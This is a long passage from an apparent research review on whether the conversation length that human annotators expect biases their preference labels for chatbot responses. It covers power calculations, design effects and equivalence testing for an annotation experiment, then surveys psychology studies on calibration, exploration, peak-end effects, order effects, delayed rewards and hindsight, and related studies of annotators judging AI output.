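The main effect of the announcement is γ, and the interaction is δ. If α is 0 and β is 1, a typical annotator judging a typical conversation would choose A with these probabilities:

| D | Told 5 turns | Told 20 turns, main effect only (γ = −0.2) | Told 20 turns, interaction only (δ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 23% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 62% |

The main effect makes annotators who expect 20 turns choose the question more often at every level of D, as if A had lost 0.2 points of reward. The interaction makes them choose the weaker response more often, whether that is A or the question. If half the pairs have D = −1 and half have D = 1, A wins 50% of the labels in both groups under the interaction, so comparing percentages would miss the effect. A reward model trained on the 20-turn labels would learn only half the gap between the responses.

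Whether either effect is a bias depends on the target judgement. The interaction could come from careless reading, but annotators might also sensibly give less weight to D when many turns remain, especially if D measures only the immediate benefit.

D needs careful measurement because errors in it make β and δ look smaller than they are. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. A single rating of a text response had a reliability of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, but averaging about nine ratings raised it to 0.74.

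Their study also shows that an average can hide variation between prompts. It randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear them, and found no significant overall shift in which response they preferred. But the effect of hearing the responses on the gap between the two ratings varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Expected length could also vary in its effect, mattering a lot for ambiguous requests and hardly at all for simple factual ones. The model should therefore include another term that lets the effect of the announcement differ between conversations.

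### How many annotators?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 55% and 50%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, four experiments in five would find it. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.50, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

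Judgements are independent in this sense only if each comes from a different annotator. Twenty judgements from one person contain less information than twenty from different people, because that person may lean towards direct answers every time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one annotator's judgements are, and the design effect shows how many more judgements the experiment needs as a result:

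design effect = 1 + (judgements per annotator − 1) × ICC

With 20 judgements per annotator and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) includes the same example. Even this small correlation nearly doubles the number of judgements needed, to about 3,050 per group.

| Judgements per annotator | Judgements per group | Annotators per group |
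|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1,870 | 375 |
| 20 | 3,050 | 153 |
| 50 | 5,390 | 108 |

Asking each annotator for more judgements has diminishing returns. However many they give, the experiment needs at least 78 annotators per group (1,560 × the assumed ICC of 0.05). Simulations in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also showed power dropping sharply when a fixed number of judgements came from only a few annotators. The ICC is a guess until somebody runs a pilot. If it were 0.10, the experiment would need about 227 annotators per group at twenty judgements each.

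Studies of this size are unusual in research on language models. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design for human evaluations at one major conference in 2019 had three workers rate 100 items. With typical variation between workers and items, that design had enough power to detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Power also depends on the number of conversations. Suppose the announcement shifts labels by five points on average, and this effect has a standard deviation of ten points across conversations. With 400 conversations, the design in the third row of the table would have about 77% power. With 40, it would have about 55%, and with 10, no number of annotators could raise power above about 35%. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend simulating the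 whole experiment to find a workable combination of people and items. Simulation can also account for differences in how many judgements annotators complete, which the simple design effect ignores.

Some of the additional comparisons require many more annotators. Detecting a five-point difference between the announcement's effects on immediate and retrospective labels would take about twice as many annotators in each of four groups, or roughly 1,220 people in total. The surprise condition provides only one judgement per person, so with about 150 people who first expected 5 turns and 150 who first expected 20, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more.

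### Repeats, order and guessing the hypothesis

Annotators don't always agree with themselves. The standard way to measure this is to give them some of the same items again later, although, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out, this takes time and money. Suppose each annotator has a settled preference but clicks the wrong response 10% of the time. They will contradict themselves on 18% of the repeated pairs, and a true difference of five points between the groups will appear as four. The experiment would then need over 50% more judgements for the same power.

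*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a good version of the test, in which annotators judged pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. The test also included pairs of identical responses to check whether annotators noticed. But a changed label isn't always an error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after a long annotation job, and some changes could reflect growing skill. Both announcement groups should therefore repeat their judgments after the same delay.

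Researchers could instead ask each annotator to judge the same pairs under both announcements, which would remove the effect of stable differences between annotators and require fewer annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two labelling formats this way. They asked 33 annotators to score responses one at a time and, on another occasion, to choose between the same responses in pairs. The two formats gave the same preference in 60% of cases. But people sometimes change their answers even when the task stays the same, so that figure alone can't show how much of the disagreement came from the format. An experiment on expected length would therefore also need annotators to judge pairs twice under the same announcement, for comparison. Annotators who hear both announcements are also more likely to notice what the experiment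 is about.

The order of the two responses should be random in both groups. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, people rated the second response more favourably, whether they read or heard it. Random order stops this bias from favouring A or B overall, though individual annotators will still disagree more. The order of the conversations should also be random. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they gave lower scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Sessions of 20 judgements seem manageable, since Broukhim and colleagues' participants got faster over 20 conversations but their ratings did not drift.

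Participants may also guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, which researchers call a demand effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the threat is limited and good design is normally enough to address it. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, which involved 2,254 people, telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on their behaviour.

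Paid annotators may be different, because they have a reason to give a client what it seems to want and could take "20 turns" as a hint to favour questions. If this remains a concern, the researchers can tell one extra group that they expect more choices of A and another that they expect fewer. If the announcement has a similar effect in both groups, guessing the hypothesis is unlikely to explain the effect.

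### Showing that an effect is negligible

If the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, expected length may have no important effect, or the experiment may have been too small to find one. Equivalence testing can distinguish these possibilities. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a procedure called two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say five percentage points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out an effect of −5 or lower, and whether the data rule out an effect of +5 or higher. If both are ruled out, the researchers can treat the effect as negligible. In practice, they can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

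When A and B are about equally popular, five points is 0.1 of a standard deviation. For that limit, Lakens gives 1,713 independent judgements per group for 80% power, assuming the true effect is zero. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.95 gives about 3,340 judgements per group, from 167 annotators, which is slightly more than detecting a five-point effect requires. A limit of two points would require about 21,000 judgements per group, from more than 1,000 annotators.

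With 167 annotators per group, the 90% interval would extend about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 1 point would give an interval from −1.8 to 3.8, and the effect would count as negligible. An estimate of 3 points would give an interval from 0.2 to 5.8. That result would be inconclusive, because an effect above five points would still be plausible and the usual 95% interval would include zero. A much larger experiment could find an effect of 2.5 points that is both clearly real and too small to matter.

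The researchers must choose the limit before they see the data, since otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to contain the result. They should register it publicly in advance, together with the definition of A, the wording of the question, the model, the number of annotators and the rules for excluding anyone. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for documenting this kind of study, also asks for the power calculation and a link to the script used to run it.

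Even if the average is within the limits, expected length could have opposite effects in different conversations, or there could be an interaction that leaves the overall percentage unchanged. To conclude that expected length hardly matters, the researchers would also need limits for δ and for how much the effect varies between conversations, and enough conversations to test those limits.

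## Psychology experiments on expected length and on judging after the event

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on AI responses, but psychologists have studied its two parts separately. Some experiments varied how much people expected to follow when they judged or chose something. Others asked people to evaluate or recall something after seeing how it turned out. The results suggest several reasons why an annotator might judge the response at turn 2 of a 20-turn conversation differently from the same response in a short one, and some of these would push the label in opposite directions.

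### Expecting more judgements to follow

In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012) asked 41 judges to rate a gymnastics performance. They led 21 to expect one performance and the other 20 to expect a series. Everyone then saw the same performance and rated it once, so a difference between the groups could not be due to anything the judges had seen earlier in the session.

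The judges could rate the performance bad, average or good. In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) report that 42.9% of the judges who expected one performance chose "bad" and 14.3% chose "good". Among those who expected eight performances, 20% chose "bad" and 5% chose "good". The share of extreme ratings was therefore 57% (12 of 21 judges) in the first group and 25% (5 of 20) in the second. With so few judges, the size of the difference is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from 4 to 61 percentage points.

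Unkelbach and Memmert attribute the result to calibration. A judge at the start of a series doesn't yet know how good or bad the later performances will be. A professor who gives the first student an A has no higher grade left for a second student who does much better, and one who fails the first student must, to be fair, fail everyone who does equally badly. A middling grade leaves room to grade later students higher or lower. Someone who expects to give only one grade doesn't need to leave that room, and so has no reason to avoid an extreme grade.

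On this account, the effect should be stronger when the series is longer, the performances are ambiguous and the judgements have consequences. The gymnastics experiment compared expecting to make one judgement with expecting to make eight, so it can't show whether expecting twenty would make people more cautious than expecting five.

Other experiments fit the calibration account but are open to another explanation. In two of them, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of oral exams in series of six. Good exams received an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth and never when they came first. Poor exams failed 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. However, someone grading the fifth exam has just seen four others, and the comparison alone might change the grade. Graders compare the first exam with every exam they can remember, including the best and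 worst of a whole career, so it may look more average than it would beside four ordinary ones. The gymnastics experiment is better evidence for calibration because neither group had anything recent to compare with.

If an annotator must score all 20 turns of a conversation from 1 to 5, calibration predicts that scores at turn 2 will be closer to 3 than in a five-turn conversation. This would rarely reverse a ranking. If two responses deserve 5 and 2 but get 4 and 3, the better one still scores higher, though by one point instead of three. If they deserve 5 and 4 but both get 4, a developer who turns scores into comparisons loses that pair because the scores are tied.

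Annotators choosing between two responses have no extreme category to avoid, unless they also mark how strongly they prefer one. Workers in Bai and colleagues' project marked this strength, and the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences. If workers were more cautious at the start of a conversation, this would have removed more early turns than late ones.

Calibration depends on how many judgements an annotator expects to make, which may differ from the number of turns. An annotator who expects to read 20 turns and make one judgement has no reason to hold back, so an experiment that asks for a single choice per conversation would miss this effect. An annotator with a hundred conversations ahead might also treat the whole session as one series. Unkelbach and Memmert leave that question open, but they suspect that people go by obvious units, such as one competition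 or one game. A conversation is probably such a unit.

### Having more choices left

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) used the horizon task, which varies how many choices people have left. Players choose between two slot machines whose average payouts they don't know. The experimenters fix the first four plays. In some games they show each machine twice, and in others one machine three times and the other once. Players then get either one free choice or six.

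A single play reveals little about a machine's average payout, because individual payouts vary around it with a standard deviation of 8 points in the version that *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes. Trying the less familiar machine may therefore earn fewer points now but provide useful information. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with six choices left can use that information in later choices, while it is worthless to a player with only one left. The fair comparison is between the only free choice in short games and the first free choice in long games, because players have had the same amount of information at that point.

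Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, ran a larger version online, in which 580 people tried to pick the biggest apples from three trees. With one pick, people chose the tree with the best record 52% of the time. With six picks, they chose it first only 42% of the time, and their first choices of a tree they knew nothing about rose from 37% to 46%. Both changes were very consistent across people, with effect sizes of 0.80 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. People got smaller apples on the first of six picks than on a single pick, but their average over all six was higher.

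A smaller, less sensible change was that people chose a tree they already knew to be poor more often with six picks (5.0% of the time) than with one (3.9%). Dubois and Hauser interpret this as random exploration, in which people ignore what they know and just try something.

The horizon task shows that people choose differently when they have more choices ahead of them. It does not test retrospective judgement, because nobody asks players after the sixth pick whether the first was wise. Players also earn points from their own choices, whereas an annotator usually earns the same whichever response wins.

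The closest match in labelling is the format where an annotator's choice determines how a live conversation continues. An annotator with 18 turns left might choose an odd response partly to see where it leads, and the label would record that curiosity as a preference. The same annotator would probably choose the safer response with only one turn left.

The prediction is weaker for an annotator who reads someone else's conversation. If annotators imagine themselves as the user, they should be more willing to choose a clarifying question at turn 2 when they expect 18 more turns than when they expect 3. In the mixed-effects model for the announcement experiment, this would make the main effect γ negative. More random choices would affect the interaction δ, because the labels would depend less on which response was better.

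### Peaks and endings

According to the peak-end rule, people's overall rating of an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment and its ending. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience hardly affects the rating.

The best-known demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which still hurt but less. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

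*Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) reports a similar pattern in hospital patients. In the study, 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up rated their pain every minute. Their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last few minutes, but were almost unrelated to the procedure's length, even though the colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes.

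In a later trial, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned half of 682 colonoscopy patients to have the instrument left still for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, against 4.9 in the other group. The effect was modest, but the random assignment makes this the strongest evidence of the three that an ending changes the memory of what preceded it.

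The meta-analysis *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found that peaks and endings together correlated at about 0.58 with overall ratings, while duration had essentially no correlation with them. The plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as peaks and endings did. People who rate an experience by its peak and end may therefore lose little accuracy in ordinary cases, and the peak-end rule matters most when the ending is unlike the rest of the experience.

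Some designers of labelling tools already rely on the rule. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) asked people to label how excited they had been during recorded video games, but only around predicted turning points. A program filled in the rest. In a study with 25 people, this reduced the workload without lowering the quality of the labels. The study didn't test whether people's memories gave too much weight to the turning points.

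The peak-end rule makes its clearest prediction about labels for whole conversations. If an annotator averages over 20 turns, turn 2 counts for 5% of the result. If the annotator averages only the peak and the end, turn 2 counts for half when it is the most striking turn and for nothing otherwise. Developers who divide the credit for a whole-conversation label equally among the turns would then give turn 2 too little credit in the first case and too much in the second.

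To predict a separate label for turn 2, we must also assume that the annotator's overall impression affects how they judge individual responses. A maddening final turn would then lower the score for a good response 18 turns earlier. Under duration neglect, a five-turn conversation with the same peak and ending should have much the same effect. These predictions depend on what the annotator has read, not on how many turns they expected at the start.

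### Revising an opinion turn by turn

An annotator who keeps changing their mind about turn 2 as the conversation goes on is closer to a juror hearing evidence than to a patient remembering pain. In 1992, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain how the order of evidence affects such opinions. Its central equation is

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_{k−1} and S_k are the opinions before and after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. People compare the item's value, s(x_k), with a reference point R. The weight w_k determines how far the opinion moves. When people ask whether each item counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and the values run from −1 to 1.

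The weight w_k depends on the current opinion, S_{k−1}. For an unfavourable item, w_k = αS_{k−1}, so a high opinion falls further than a low one. For a favourable item, w_k = β(1 − S_{k−1}), so a low opinion rises further than a high one. The constants α and β measure how sensitive someone is to unfavourable and favourable evidence, respectively.

Suppose that α and β are both 1 and an annotator starts with an opinion of 0.5 about the response at turn 2. One later turn makes that response look good (+0.5) and another makes it look bad (−0.5). If the good turn comes first, the opinion rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the bad turn comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the turn that comes last has more influence, which is a recency effect.

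If both later turns are favourable, with values of +0.5 and +0.3, either order takes the opinion to 0.825. The model therefore predicts recency only when the evidence conflicts. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions and found significant recency with conflicting evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

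This example assumes that the annotator revises the opinion after every turn. People who give only one judgement at the end may instead start from their first impression and adjust it once for everything that followed, usually by too little. That produces a primacy effect. For mixed evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn made these predictions:

| Series of evidence | Judged step by step | Judged once at the end |
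|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

They expected recency throughout the second row because people find it hard to hold many complicated items in mind and so revise their judgment as they go, even if nobody asks for an answer until the end. They expected people to respond less and less to each new item in a long series, which they took to mean about 17 items or more.

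Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested part of this with a mock murder case. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged the defendant after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did. People who judged after each set of four pieces showed no significant order effect, although the model predicts recency in a task this complex.

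Qiao and Lagnado suggest that this second group fitted the evidence into a single story, in which the order mattered less. That group also gave one judgement halfway through, so this wasn't a pure test of judging at the end. In a follow-up with 93 people, participants judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once. The final difference was about 5 points and not significant, but a rough 95% interval runs from −4 to 15, so the effect could still be considerable.

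Recency may not be an error in combining evidence. In the first study, people's step-by-step judgements were close to what probability theory implied, given their own earlier opinions and their own estimates of how strong each new piece was. The order may have changed how strong the evidence seemed, and people may then have combined those impressions fairly well. But *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* reports recency even with coloured beads from a hidden box, which are about as clear as evidence can be. It attributes this to people giving too little weight to what they already believed.

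An annotator who re-scores the turn-2 response after every later turn should therefore be swayed most by the latest turns, as long as some of them count for the response and others against it. The model is harder to apply if the annotator gives only one verdict, after turn 20. By then eighteen turns have followed the response, which is just enough for the series to count as long, so the first impression may persist.

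Not every model predicts that long series favour first impressions. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) simulated people who work through a series of options and keep a current favourite. Early options gained a sizeable advantage only when the series was fairly short or people were very reluctant to drop their favourite. Choosing a favourite differs from revising an opinion of one response, but this result is another reason not to assume that an annotator's first impression will last for 20 turns.

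### Benefits that arrive late

A reader sees the drawback of a clarifying question at turn 2 immediately, while its benefits appear in later turns. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, studied how well people combine immediate and delayed information about rewards. Participants repeatedly chose between coloured or patterned shapes, each worth a certain number of points. They saw part of those points right after each choice and the rest one trial later, after their next choice.

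Both parts counted equally towards participants' earnings, which they received at the end of the session, so they had no reason to prefer points that appeared early. Yet among the 177 people in the main analyses, the immediate part had 2.4 times as much influence on choices as the delayed part in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. People chose correctly 88% and 77% of the time in the two studies when the better shape showed more of its points early, but 53% and 62% of the time when it showed more of them late.

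Practice made the bias worse, as the influence of the immediate points grew faster than that of the delayed points. A further 57 people watched another participant's first 63 choices before making their own, and they too gave more weight to immediate points. This suggests that people can show the bias without making the original choices, which matters for annotators who read conversations they took no part in. The strength of the bias varied between people, and across four studies the best-fitting model for about a third of participants had no difference between immediate and delayed points.

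In the earlier worked example, response B, the clarifying question, was better in conversations of more than six turns. A bias of this size would raise that threshold to 8 turns if an annotator gives immediate benefits 1.4 times as much weight, and to 13 turns if the ratio is 2.4. The bias would therefore reverse the annotator's preference in medium-length conversations, but the annotator would still prefer B in a 20-turn conversation.

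That calculation extrapolates well beyond the experiment, which had only one delayed payment and a delay of one trial. Annotators might find it harder to notice and add up small benefits spread over eighteen turns, so the question could lose even in a long conversation. Annotators can also scroll back through a transcript, whereas the participants had to learn the values from experience.

### Knowing how it turned out

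After reading all 20 turns, an annotator usually knows whether the response at turn 2 led to a useful result. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the decision-maker couldn't have known the result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked people to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a patient with a heart condition. The descriptions gave the same risks and benefits and differed only in whether the operation succeeded. People rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded. An annotator with the same bias would give the response at turn 2 a higher score if the conversation went well. This is an error if annotators are meant to judge the choice itself, but not necessarily if they are meant to judge how much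 the response actually helped.

Outcomes can also change people's memories of their own decisions. *I would not have done that* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) showed this in three experiments, with 500 people in the analyses. In the first, 300 people searched for black squares in a six-by-six grid and lost a point for every white square they touched. After the participants had played three more rounds on other grids, the experimenters showed them where the black squares in the first grid had been and asked them to repeat their original guesses in the same order, including mistakes. Participants could earn a bonus of $2 for success or $1 for coming close.

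Participants touched 13.78 white squares on average in the first round, but only 8.61 when they tried to repeat it, typically little more than two minutes later. A separate group of 49 people, who only estimated the number of mistakes, also guessed far too low, at 7.29 instead of 12.49, so impatience with clicking doesn't seem to be the reason.

People were partly aware of the problem, since 60% said they had touched fewer white squares the second time. But those who believed they had reproduced the right number were still almost five short.

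The experiment was designed to test whether people who learn a rule later remember their first round as if they had known it all along, and it found no such effect. For half of the participants, the grids in rounds two to four were symmetrical. These people evidently learned the rule, because by round four they made 7.83 mistakes against 12.01 in the other group. Sawa and colleagues expected them to recall fewer mistakes from the first round, but the two groups recalled about the same number, 8.33 and 8.89, and the difference was not significant.

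Even the large effect could come from ordinary forgetting. Players who did better in this game also clicked fewer squares, so someone who forgot some of their clicks would seem to remember a better performance. The other two experiments avoided this problem by having participants make exactly one choice in every trial.

In the second experiment, 100 people chose one of three boxes in each of 60 trials, trying to find the one that held gems. They then saw the same boxes again and earned points for repeating their choices. They repeated 70% of the choices that had found gems and 63% of those that hadn't. Guessing would give 33%.

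One of the three positions never held gems, and participants gradually learned to avoid it. They chose it in 25% of the original trials and in 24% when trying to repeat their choices, a tiny but statistically significant difference. In the repeat, they avoided the position from the first trials onwards, even though they hadn't yet learned to do so when they originally made those choices.

In the third experiment, which had another 100 people and 50 trials, Sawa and colleagues explained the rule before the repeat and marked the box that had held the gems. If people had been knowingly picking the right answers, this should have made the distortion larger. Memory barely changed, at 69% for successes and 62% for failures. Participants were about 5 points out of 100 more confident when correctly remembering a success than a failure.

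This time, people did not avoid the bad position significantly more in the repeat than they had originally. Sawa and colleagues think that people who can see the answer may partly correct for its influence. That is possible, but a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the next don't show that the two experiments differ, especially when the first result was so small.

When people forgot that they had chosen the gems, they could pick either of two wrong boxes. In both experiments, they picked the position that never held gems about 40% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing. They also preferred boxes marked with higher numbers, which were the more sensible bets. People apparently filled gaps in their memory with what they would choose now.

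These results apply most directly to an annotator who judged the responses at turn 2 before reading on. If that annotator chose A and the conversation then made B look better, they may later remember choosing B, or at least doubting A. A developer who wants immediate judgements has to record them at the time, because asking annotators after turn 20 what they first thought can't recover them. The effect is less relevant to annotators who start with a finished transcript, because they have no earlier judgement to misremember.

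### Where the predictions conflict

Imagine that the model asks a clarifying question at turn 2 of a 20-turn conversation. The user's answer makes the next 17 turns more useful, but at turn 20 the model makes an infuriating mistake that has nothing to do with the question. The experiments suggest several different effects on an annotator's opinion of the question:

| Mechanism | Likely effect on the verdict | When it would appear |
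|---|---|---|
| Calibration, if every turn needs a score | Closer to the middle of the scale | Immediately |
| Exploring more when many turns remain | More favourable | Immediately |
| Underweighting delayed benefits | Less favourable | After later turns |
| Recency or the peak-end rule | Less favourable, because of turn 20 | After later turns |
| Primacy | Close to the first impression | After later turns |

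The effects in the "Immediately" rows depend on what the annotator expects, so the announcement experiment could detect them as soon as people have read turn 2. The other effects depend mainly on what the annotator has read, so they would alter retrospective labels even if nobody had mentioned the conversation's length.

These effects could easily hide one another. An annotator who expects 20 turns might begin by favouring the question, then lose patience after seeing its drawbacks immediately and its benefits only gradually. If the two effects were equally strong, the annotator's retrospective labels would look the same as those of someone influenced by neither. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because their measures share no common scale: the share of extreme ratings, a choice between apple trees, remembered pain and the probability of guilt.

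The disagreement between primacy and recency is more fundamental, because both are predictions about how people use the same evidence. Researchers could settle it by moving the infuriating mistake from turn 20 to turn 3 in half of the transcripts. If the question at turn 2 gets lower scores when the mistake comes at turn 20, recency has the stronger effect. Researchers would have to make sure that the question contributed equally to the mistake in both positions.

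### Two responses on one screen

Most of these experiments differ from preference labelling because people could no longer examine what they were judging. The students couldn't put a hand back into the same cold water before deciding, and Sawa and colleagues' participants couldn't look up their old guesses. An annotator can usually scroll up and reread both responses. Rereading should weaken any effect that comes from forgetting, if annotators bother to do it. It may not reduce outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's participants also had the relevant facts in front of them.

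Comparing two responses directly also removes some influences that would distort separate scores. If an annotator has become annoyed by the time they reach turn 20 and marks everything down by a point, both responses at turn 2 lose a point and the better one still scores higher. The cold-water and colonoscopy studies are therefore a better guide to scores for single responses than to choices between two.

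However, the evidence in a long conversation is much less clear than points or gems. Participants in the delayed-feedback experiments only had to add two small numbers, and many still got the balance wrong. Annotators have to decide whether turn 9 went well because of a question at turn 2, an excellent answer at turn 8, or the user finally explaining the problem clearly. Their expectations and impressions can therefore influence the answer more, though annotators also have more reason to stop and think.

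Raters who reread both responses also can't see how the conversation would have gone after the unused one. If the conversation continued from the clarifying question, its ending can make that question look wise or foolish, but it doesn't change how the direct answer looks.

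## Experiments with people who judge AI responses

No published experiment seems to have varied how long annotators expect a conversation to be and measured the effect on their preference labels for earlier responses. Researchers have varied other labelling conditions, such as what annotators believe about the system, how the question is worded and how much of the conversation they see, and these changes usually affected the labels. But some of the experiments used driving videos, a grid game or responses written by people, so they only partly show how an annotator would judge turn 2 of a long conversation with a chatbot.

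### Near misses

In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) controlled the actual length of conversations rather than the expected length. They built two chatbots on GPT-4, one that answered immediately and one that asked up to three, five or seven clarifying questions before answering. Each of 24 participants asked each chatbot three questions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Some questions suited discussion, such as whether any bad situation can become a good one, and others were simple requests, such as where to watch a particular series.

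For questions that suited discussion, average satisfaction was 3.64 with an immediate answer, 3.44 after three clarifying questions, 3.57 after five and 4.33 after seven. For simple requests, it was 4.36 with an immediate answer and between 4.13 and 4.20 after clarifying questions. Only the difference between 3.64 and 4.33 was significant (p = 0.041). That result depends on 12 of the longest conversations, and could easily have arisen by chance given how many averages were compared. Crowdworkers who read the conversations afterwards saw no large differences in quality.

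Participants rated each conversation after it ended, so the study has no labels for individual responses. Nobody told them in advance how the chatbots differed. Someone who had already answered seven clarifying questions in two conversations probably expected seven more in the third, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure this. One participant said they would want the direct chatbot when in a rush and the other when they had time to talk. Someone who judges a response as a choice should think this way, although the participant was talking about their own time, not a number of turns.

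One evaluation method in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) also comes close to the missing experiment, because its question mentions length. Annotators compared two responses at each turn and chose the one they would prefer "in a long conversation". The phrase could well lead people to expect many turns, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether it affected their choices. Adding a second group that read "in a short conversation" would have made this a rough version of the experiment.

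The work of labelling can affect how long conversations last. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, people talked to a model and labelled the conversation as they went. At every turn they tagged changes in mood, made several yes-or-no judgements, wrote an ideal response and compared three alternatives. The minimum length was five or six turns, and only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six. *AttuneBench* attributes this to the amount of work per turn, but didn't test that explanation by varying the workload.

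Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Beyond Turing* that paid users of dialogue systems will abandon their original goal if pursuing it means a longer conversation. In their example, a paid user asks for an Eritrean restaurant, then agrees when the system asks whether any kind of food will do. If this is common, expected conversation length affects what users say, and therefore which responses annotators judge, before it can affect the labels.

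### What the system will do next

The closest analogue to changing expected length is an experiment that changed what people expected of a self-driving car. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, start from the regret model, which assumes that people judge an action by how good things could be if every later choice were perfect. They suggest that people instead imagine the choices this particular system would make. Leaving out a scaling constant and the discount factor, their model is

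P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(ΣAᵇ over σ₁ − ΣAᵇ over σ₂)

Aᵇ(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is than the system's usual behaviour in state s, if the system afterwards behaves as the annotator expects.

The effect of such beliefs would depend on how long annotators expect the conversation to be. In the earlier example, a clarifying question made every later turn worth 2 instead of 1, which assumed that the model would make good use of the user's reply. An annotator who thinks the model will ignore the reply half the time should value those turns at 1.5 on average. Asking the question is then better only in conversations of more than 11 turns, instead of more than 6. Two annotators who both expect eight turns could therefore disagree about whether the model should ask, just because one trusts the model more.

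To test whether beliefs affect preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking another car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third, a control group, saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster, with less room for error, and the other drove more cautiously.

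People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would favour the cautious clips more about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

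This is good evidence that a short introduction can change preferences, but the analysis left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues randomly dropped eight more to make the groups equal. They then used only the answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. People reported their confidence after watching the videos, so the crash may have changed which answers they felt sure about. Aronow and colleagues found the same problem with dropping people who fail a manipulation check.

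The crash video may also have worked by making accidents easy to imagine, whatever people thought about this car. But according to ratings by GPT-4, participants who saw the video wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, which suggests that their beliefs changed. A video of a different car crashing would have been a useful comparison. An experiment on expected length has a similar problem, because the words "20 turns" might make people think of tedious conversations as well as long ones.

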